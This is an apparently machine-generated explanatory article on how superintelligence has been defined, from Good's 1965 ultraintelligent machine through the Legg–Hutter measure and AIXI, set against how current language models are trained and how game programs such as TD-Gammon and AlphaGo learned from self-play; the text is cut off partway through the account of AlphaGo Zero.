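# Definitions of superintelligence and whether current machine learning can reach it

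## The question and the learning methods it concerns

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers also call it artificial superintelligence (ASI), and distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a human on most cognitive tasks. They disagree about whether machine learning, as companies now practise it, can produce superintelligence, partly because they define the term differently.

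AGI and ASI are both defined by how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them, and these can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as the science journalist George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, while the first large language models (networks that predict text, the technology behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. A superintelligence has to be both broad and superhuman, so *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper places AGI at the level of the median person and ASI above large organisations of experts, with a wide gap between them. Everyday usage is looser, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says in Musser's article that many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call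 ASI.

In December 2026, the strongest models can operate a computer much as an office worker does, and AI has produced new proofs in research mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list one for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In September, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra probably marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some veteran AGI researchers reply that today's systems still learn too inefficiently or lack creativity.

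### Three questions

Arguments about superintelligence and machine learning often conflate three questions. The first is what counts as superintelligence, including whom the system must outperform, at what, and by how much. The second is whether a system can reach superintelligence using only human data (the text, images, code, examples and ratings that people produce) or must learn from its own experience, meaning the results of its own actions. The third is whether today's methods are enough to reach it.

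Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can believe that learning from experience is indispensable and also that today's methods suffice, because they already include a phase of trial and error. One could also consistently believe that human data would be enough and that today's methods fail for an unrelated reason, such as the design of the network.

The definition of superintelligence matters most, because it can change whether today's methods suffice even when the facts stay the same. Suppose those methods, pushed to their limit, produce a system that matches a good specialist in every field but never exceeds one. No human has that range, and Genewein and colleagues grant that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence. By that standard, today's methods would suffice. Their working definition, however, requires a system that reliably outperforms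 tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. A single copy of the specialist-level system would fall well short of this, so by the stricter definition today's methods would not suffice.

Two details of the stricter definition affect what counts as superintelligence. The imaginary experts have only the technology and culture of 2010, because experts with better tools could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the work. A superintelligence may also consist of millions of copies running in parallel, so a large enough group of all-round specialists might meet the definition even if a single copy would not.

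### How developers make a present-day model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Developers train the model by adjusting these weights in several stages, which differ mainly in the signal that determines whether each weight goes up or down. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, still lists pretraining and reinforcement learning among the research behind it. The sentence "She filled the kettle and made a pot of tea" and the multiplication 17 × 24 can illustrate the signal at each stage.

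The weights start as random numbers, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of mostly human-made text and have it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). For example, after "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token in the text is "tea" and the network gave it probability p, the network's error, or loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. An algorithm then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining produces a base model. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety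 Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

Pretraining treats arithmetic like any other text. If a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408", the target after the equals sign is 408, but if another page misprints the product as 418, the target there is 418. Pretraining rewards agreement with the text, so it favours true statements only to the extent that people wrote true ones.

A base model has learned a great deal but does little on request. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, calls this "knowledge without behavior". Given the question "What is 17 × 24?", the model may well continue with "What is 18 × 25?", since questions on a worksheet tend to follow one another. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, many of them written by people. The response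 to the multiplication question might explain that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. An instruction to put a sentence into the present tense might be paired with "She fills the kettle and makes a pot of tea." The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text it now predicts demonstrates how to answer.

Comparing two answers is quicker than writing a demonstration. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators judge which of several answers is most helpful or accurate, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 higher than B, it is about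 88%.

Reinforcement learning (RL) begins at this point. It is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The algorithm then maximises the average of r − βD, where r is the reward model's score, D measures the drift from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Some developers leave out the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

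Human ratings suit the kettle sentence well. A request for a livelier version has no correct answer, but people have preferences, and the reward model can approximate them. Ratings are less dependable for the sum. Annotators will probably prefer an answer with its working shown to 408 alone, and an annotator in a hurry may prefer neat working that ends in the wrong answer, 418.

RL with a verifiable reward replaces the annotator with a program that compares the model's final answer with 408 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the model makes eight attempts and two of them end in 408, the average reward is 0.25. In one common variant, training subtracts this average from each reward, so each correct attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The tokens in the correct attempts become more probable and those in the wrong attempts less so. Nobody has to write out the steps,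 and any route that ends in 408 gets the same reward, even one that no person would have written down. If all eight attempts fail, however, every difference is zero and the attempts provide no signal for updating the weights. As *What Broke & Why* puts it, RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

No program can check in this way whether the kettle sentence reads well. Developers use verifiable rewards mainly for mathematics, code and other tasks with a testable result. When they train a model for such work, they often skip the human comparisons and go straight from supervised fine-tuning to RL. Pretraining used to take the vast majority of the computation. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages have begun to match and exceed it, and that many of these stages rely on artificial RL tasks and highly curated data.

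Developers then freeze the weights and release the model. If a user tells the model that 17 × 24 is 408, that statement goes into its context window, the text it can use while answering. The weights don't change, so a new conversation without that text starts with the same model as before. In her 2025 talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes this as one big round of learning plus whatever fits into the context window, with no good method for anything in between. Developers do publish updated versions after more fine-tuning, and they connect models to databases of recent facts. But continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps learning without losing earlier skills, remains a research problem.

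A model with fixed weights can still do better on a question if it uses more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model. It can use this compute to write a chain of thought, a sequence of intermediate steps, or to make repeated attempts. If each attempt at the question succeeds with probability 0.25, independently of the others, then eight attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, though a person or a program must still identify the correct answer.

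A model can also use tools. For example, it can write "17*24" as a line of code, which a separate program runs, and the result, 408, enters the context window as text. Developers also write software around the model, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, keep notes and work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. A model equipped in this way is called an AI agent. It can therefore be hard to judge what the whole system can do from the weights alone.

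### Extending the paradigm and replacing it

Genewein and colleagues use "the current paradigm" to mean pretraining on human data, then fine-tuning and RL, then running the model with fixed weights, inference compute, tools and document retrieval. They distinguish evolutions, or extensions, of this paradigm from paradigm shifts. Evolutions are improvements that a large community is already pursuing with frontier models, such as near-unlimited context, continual learning and training for reliable decisions in interactive settings. Paradigm shifts replace something basic, for example by introducing entirely new network architectures or optimisation procedures, starting training with RL instead of prediction, or using hardware that imitates biological neurons.

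The boundary between the present paradigm and a paradigm shift is not entirely firm. It depends partly on how many people are working on an idea, so an idea can cross it just by becoming popular. *From AGI to ASI* treats learned world models, a system's internal models of how its surroundings change, as a research direction within the present paradigm, but explicit world models as a possible shift. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), which uses a similar scheme, classes both world models and search at the time of use as paradigm shifts, although Genewein and colleagues treat such search as part of present practice.

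Critics and defenders of "current methods" often mean different things by the term. Many critics mean only the bare recipe of larger networks, more text and next-token prediction. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the field would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", as quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article from the news site Transformer. Genewein and colleagues agree that the bare recipe is insufficient for either AGI or ASI, but add that standard practice has already moved well beyond it.

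Defenders of current machine learning usually use the term to mean the practice, including what researchers will add to it next. Toner observes that nobody simply took GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and made it bigger. She would rather ask whether the field is on a good branch of possible technologies or must backtrack and take another. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall the old objection that language models think only in a single pass. This was a fair description until developers had models write long chains of reasoning and then review them, though these systems are still called language models.

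The critics could all say that current methods are not enough, but they also disagree about how much to discard. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares their positions by arranging AI methods like a family tree. LeCun would keep deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, but abandon the language-model branch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects to need deep learning combined with something else. The founders profiled in Transformer disagree in similar ways. LeCun's company works on networks that predict a compressed, abstract state of the world, whereas language models predict raw tokens. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, wants systems that learn from experience and play without imitating human data at all. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, would keep the language model and combine it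 with a symbolic procedure, a set of explicit rules for manipulating concepts.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. Such an idea could either extend the current paradigm or replace it.

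## Definitions from 1965 to 2014

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design even better ones, a process he called an intelligence explosion.

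In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled only at technical work would not qualify. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

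In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three levels of artificial intelligence. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition, on a reference page at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, grades performance separately in each domain. The grades rise from subhuman through par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman and strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) to optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Yudkowsky includes the optimal grade to cover simple tasks such as noughts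 and crosses, in which no machine can be strongly superhuman because a careful human can always force a draw.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Comparison group | Margin | How the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | "Far surpass" | No condition |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | No condition |
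| Bostrom's 2014 book | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | Greatly exceeds them | No condition |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Whatever a general measure of intelligence covers | The most intelligent human | The gap between that human and a mouse | No condition |
| Yudkowsky, at LessWrong | All cognitive domains | All humans | Significant, or optimal performance | No condition |

The margin is the vaguest part of these definitions. Chalmers's mouse comparison is more exact than "far" or "much" only if there is a scale that covers mice, people and machines, and his 2010 paper doesn't provide one. Suppose the mouse scores 1 and the cleverest human scores 100. If "as far beyond" refers to the difference between scores, AI++ begins at 199. If it refers to the ratio, AI++ begins at 10,000. Chalmers recognizes that his argument can succeed or fail depending on the scale, and assumes a measure that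 agrees with ordinary intuitions. He also considers comparing systems on specific capacities, such as programming ability, instead of general intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define any of the three levels, but the 2010 paper does define them.

Good wrote that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

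Good and Bostrom compare the machine with individuals, so a machine that outdid every individual scientist but achieved less than a whole research field would, in that respect, meet their definitions. Yudkowsky's page also includes groups. It requires efficiency, meaning that no person or group should be able to spot a predictable error in the machine's estimates or find a better plan than the one it chose. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low. An advantage of this requirement is that people can test for failure. If they keep finding such errors, the system is probably not superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues set a still higher standard by comparing the machine with tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

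These differences affect how to classify the hypothetical system that matches a good specialist in every field but never exceeds one. It does not meet the definitions of Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom (1998), because the best human in each field is at least as good as the system. Under Chalmers's definitions, it might count as AI+ if the general measure gives credit for breadth, but hardly as AI++.

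### Speed, collective and quality forms

Bostrom's *FAQ* (August 1998) distinguished "weak superintelligence", a human-like brain running at a higher speed, from "strong superintelligence", an intellect that is also better in kind. He argued that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, and said some people think a similar gap could separate human brains from something better. He added that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

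By 2014 Bostrom had distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. The reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote his simplest example, a whole brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Running at 10,000 times biological speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence, as defined on the EA Forum, consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists today across a wide range of broad fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

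The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. In *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 discussion guide to Bostrom's book, Katja Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Bostrom expects collectives to do best on problems that divide into parts that members can solve in parallel and verify independently.

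In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 scheme added a collective form, so a group can be superintelligent, and existing companies fail to qualify only because they are not capable enough. According to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom keeps the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups.

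Other authors deny that speed is a form of intelligence. Chalmers assumes that a system that becomes faster, with no other relevant change, is no more intelligent. He would therefore class an emulation of an average person running at 10,000 times normal speed only as AI, whereas Bostrom would class it as a superintelligence. Wilks (2019) objects that engineers can always raise speed by adding parallel hardware, and he finds it hard to relate this to any advance in a program's intelligence. A very large memory with efficient and reliable retrieval seems to him a better candidate. Good had similarly written that the near magic of human memory lies in recall rather than retention.

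A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one, so one could argue that quality is a kind of speed. But someone would have to write that program first, and the person carrying it out need not understand it.

The disagreement matters in practice because developers can run a trained model on faster hardware without changing what it has learned. Doing so could turn a human-level model into a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, if the speedup were large enough, but not by Chalmers's.

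### What the early authors expected about learning

None of these definitions sets a condition on learning, so a system that learned only from human data could meet any of them if it performed well enough. Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly leaves open how the superintelligence works and whether it is conscious. Chalmers stipulates that only behaviour counts. These writers did have views, though, about how people would probably build such a machine.

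Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. If its designers chose the right parameters and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs, it would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and people would teach it much as they teach a child. He also wanted it to use ordinary language fluently so that its instructor could teach it quickly.

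Good was wary of memorised human knowledge. A chess program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed removing the effect of "mere parrot learning" by shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions. But he did not consider imagination to be beyond routine. He observed that many ideas that take imagination for an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine might look imaginative even to its own programmer.

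In 1998 the main example of a machine built from human knowledge was Cyc, an encyclopaedic database of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been entering by hand for over a decade. Bostrom doubted that this approach would persuade sceptics, and preferred methods that need less human input. He thought that with enough hardware and the right program, a machine could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects around it. He was less hopeful about backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects a network's error. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it to train networks with many billions of weights, so a method that seems limited at one size can still work at another.

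Chalmers listed machine learning as one of several routes to human-level AI, along with brain emulation, artificial evolution and direct programming, the last of which he thought unlikely to succeed. He asked whether people could extend each route past the human level. A more exact brain emulation is only a closer copy of that brain, but if machine learning produced human-level AI, researchers could probably improve the algorithm and prolong the learning. This is an early argument that the method of learning affects how capable a system can become, although Chalmers did not consider algorithms that learn mostly from text written by people.

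### The Legg–Hutter measure

Chalmers had to assume a measure of intelligence that applies to any system. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) had proposed one three years earlier in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and then turned that statement into a formula.

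The formula uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads, with a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, 0 or 2 may be better, and an intelligent agent will learn this from the results and change its guess.

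An agent's score, its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

Legg and Hutter treat the agent, π, as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Because total reward is capped, Legg and Hutter do not need a separate rule for weighing early rewards against late ones.

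K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no short program produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ (capital upsilon) is the total.

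Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because no one can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and agents that make the same kind of guess score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

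A simplified version with three environments, X, Y and Z, shows how the score works. Agent A does very well in X and poorly in Y and Z, and agent B does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| Y | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
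| Z | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.019 |
| Score | | | | 0.253 | | 0.244 |

A scores slightly higher because its one strength is in the simplest environment. A specialist in something complicated scores much lower. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess, has a very low score because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program that records only which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher.

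The complexities depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language, since some things take less code in one language than in another. Suppose a different reference machine gives X a complexity of 3 and Y a complexity of 2. A's score falls to 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.03125, or 0.166. B's score stays at 0.244, so B now ranks as the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

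### AIXI, the ideal learner

The agent AIXI has the highest possible score. Hutter had described AIXI several years earlier, and the measure grew out of a ranking of agents in which AIXI comes first.

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's complexity, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. After every observation and reward, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If X, Y and Z were the only hypotheses, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5, their initial probabilities would be about 62%, 31% and 8%. If X and Y then assigned a probability of one half to each of the next five observations, while Z correctly predicted all five with certainty, the probability of Z would rise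 from 8% to 73%, even though Z is the most complex of the three.

This method is called Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. It predicts the next observation by taking a weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. Genewein and colleagues explain that it makes the fewest prediction mistakes of any method, averaged over all computable environments.

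AIXI then uses the predictions to plan. It considers every possible sequence of actions and responses, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward over the long run. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for planning with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none, but if it climbs, it then slides down and receives sixteen times the reward for one round of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. AIXI also experiments, because an action that reveals something about the environment can lead to more reward later. It stops experimenting when the reward it expects to gain from more information no longer exceeds the reward it would give up to get it.

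AIXI is therefore a learner. At the start it has no information about its particular environment except that simpler ones are more probable, and its score includes whatever it loses while learning more. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI should be compared with a network design together with its training algorithm, rather than with a finished language model. Comparing it with a finished model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised model might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set grew broader.

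The verbal definitions measure what a system can do, however it gained the ability. Legg and Hutter are more interested in how quickly it adapts. They call the ability to solve a difficult problem immediately "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". But they require no particular mechanism, and accept that even an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it earned a high score. A language model with fixed weights can also score points for learning, because its actions can depend on the history in its context window. It is at a disadvantage in environments where it has to remember or absorb more than the window can hold.

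### Objections to the measure

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score or build AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be usable as a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although in practice they can check only for some regularities. A practical intelligence test could try an agent in a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure that takes a program's running time into account. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical approximation.

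This answers the conceptual objection, but the measure still provides no threshold for superintelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score. Because much of the brain specialises in handling signals from the human senses, they wondered whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as humans across all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues take the idea of a continuum from the measure rather than using the score literally. They place AGI some way up the continuum, ASI well above AGI, and AIXI at the end.

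The dependence on the reference machine is harder to answer. Any such machine can imitate any other if it has an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If interpreters of c bits are enough to translate in both directions, changing machines alters each complexity by at most c bits and each weight by a factor of at most 2^c. This limit is loose, since a change of one bit was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B, and a 100-bit interpreter would allow a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter suggest using only very simple reference machines, and expect the choice among them to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The example gives this some support, since B, which did equally well everywhere, kept the same score. But they offer no proof, and concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

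Critics also question whether AI should be tested on all computable worlds, given that people need it to be useful in this one. Genewein and colleagues reply that narrowing the set requires strong assumptions about which environments matter, and that excluding some would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. Another option is to keep every environment but choose a reference machine that gives more weight to the tasks people care about. This makes the measure more relevant but sacrifices some of its neutrality, which was its main attraction.

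*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter use the razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. This weighting also lets them avoid the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight. Anyone who rejects the razor therefore needs another reason for unequal weights.

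Another problem is that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses can include AIXI or another agent of the same kind. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for other universal agents and treats the agent as part of its environment.

### From AIXI to pretraining

Hutter and Legg co-wrote the 2026 paper by Genewein and colleagues, which uses AIXI to argue that the current paradigm might lead to superintelligence. The argument starts from the fact that prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives a token probability p, the pretraining loss for that token is −log₂ p, which is also the number of bits an efficient code needs to record it. A token such as "tea" needs 1 bit if its probability is 0.5 and 6.6 bits if its probability is 0.01. So when training lowers the loss, the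 network becomes better at compressing text.

Researchers had proposed text compression as a test of machine intelligence well before large language models. When Legg and Hutter reviewed the idea in 2007, the best programs could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character. People could reach about 1 bit because they can also draw on their knowledge of the world and the logic of the text.

Solomonoff induction is the theoretical ideal of prediction, and therefore of compression. It weighs every computable explanation of the data, which no real computer can do, but a large network can learn to approximate the result. Through training on many kinds of data, its weights come to encode a way of predicting that resembles weighing hypotheses, without going through them one by one. Genewein and colleagues cite theoretical work according to which this method could in principle reach the universal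 limit. On this view, pretraining approximates universal compression with limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale.

The paper also cites results which suggest that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does, though a predictor is not yet an agent. To make it one, developers would need to add planning and decision-making, for example by having the model search through possible actions before it chooses one. If this is right, extensions of the current paradigm might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle.

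Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The arguments depend on the network being able to represent a good enough predictor and on the training algorithm being powerful enough to find it. It is also unclear how closely today's scaffolding, or the habits a model learns in RL, approximate the planning that AIXI requires. Present models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and Genewein and colleagues do not rule out that more basic shortcomings will appear. The theory also does not provide a practical recipe. They compare it to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself for an engineer to build a modern engine. With brute-force approximations of AIXI, even steady gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

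Some of Legg and Hutter's reservations from 2007 also apply. They thought it unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily translate into a general-purpose AI. They also criticised tests that only ask a system to predict, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". AIXI learns from the results of its own actions, whereas a network in pretraining learns mostly from records of what people did and wrote.

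Genewein and colleagues themselves note that watching others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. Hospital records, for example, might show that patients who take a certain drug die more often, but only because doctors give it to the sickest. A system could predict those records perfectly and still be unable to predict what would happen if it prescribed the drug itself. It may find the answer in the published results of a clinical trial, but if nobody has run one, the system may need to do so.

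## Game programs that outgrew human examples, 1959 to 2021

The belief that a machine can surpass its teachers by learning from its own experience comes largely from board games. In a 1947 lecture in London, Alan Turing had called for a machine that learns from experience. *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, by Copeland and Proudfoot, identifies this as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. According to FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation*, Turing wanted the machine to interact with people so that it could adapt to their standards, a more modest aim than exceeding them. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a text from about 1951, he wrote that without learning, even a machine elaborate enough to do well on any range of tests would "give itself away" by repeating the same sort of mistake.

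*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) showed that a program could learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote it after 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. The program scored positions with a formula, which it adjusted by playing against a copy of itself. Samuel provided the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, and the program worked out how much each feature counted and whether it was good or bad.

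Samuel's program could outplay him, but in 1967 it still could not beat checkers masters, even after improving greatly, as he reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*. Part of the improvement came from better "book learning", in which the program studied records of expert play, so Samuel had gone back to human examples.

### Temporal-difference learning and TD-Gammon

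Samuel's program was also the first to use temporal-difference learning, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, turned the idea into a general method in 1988. A program using it does not wait for the end of a game to correct its estimate of a position. It moves the estimate towards the one it makes a step later:

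new V(s) = V(s) + α × (r + V(s′) − V(s))

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current position, V(s′) is the estimate for the next one, r is any reward received in between, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose V is the estimated chance of winning, α is 0.5, and the program starts with an estimate of 0.5 for two positions, A and B. In its first game it goes from A to B and then wins. The step from A to B changes nothing, because the two estimates are equal. The win raises the estimate for B to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.75. In the second game the program again goes from A to B, and the estimate for A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 0.625, before the game is over. After many games, the results have influenced estimates all the way back to the opening, although no person has labelled any position as good or bad.

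In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used this method to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that played backgammon against itself. It surpassed his previous program, Neurogammon, which had learned from moves that human experts chose. After about 1.5 million games, TD-Gammon played nearly as well as the best humans, and experts changed some of their opening moves after studying its choices. Its strongest versions still used some input features that Tesauro had designed with expert knowledge.

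Chess and Go proved harder. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reviews the earlier attempts at chess. NeuroChess, which combined temporal-difference learning with 175 handcrafted features, won only 13% of its games against a conventional program. Meep, which trained by self-play, defeated international masters in 13 of 15 games. But DeepChess, the strongest learned chess program in the review, had learned from human games. In Go, two programs that used temporal-difference learning and self-play reached only a weak amateur level. So before 2016, it was far from obvious that learning from self-play was better than learning from human examples.

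### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in 2016, learned from both human games and self-play. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict expert moves, then improved it through reinforcement learning. The company trained a separate value network to predict the winner of games the policy network played against itself. During a match, the program combined the two networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1.

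Kahn (2026) writes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee was so unconventional that expert commentators took it for a mistake. It later proved to be a key to the win. Kahn points out that if people had rated each move, as they rate a chatbot's answers, they might have marked this one down. This is a good argument against relying on human ratings, but a weaker one against learning from human examples, because AlphaGo had started by doing that.

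AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without human games. For any position, its single network assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network's weights start as random numbers, so its predictions are useless at first.

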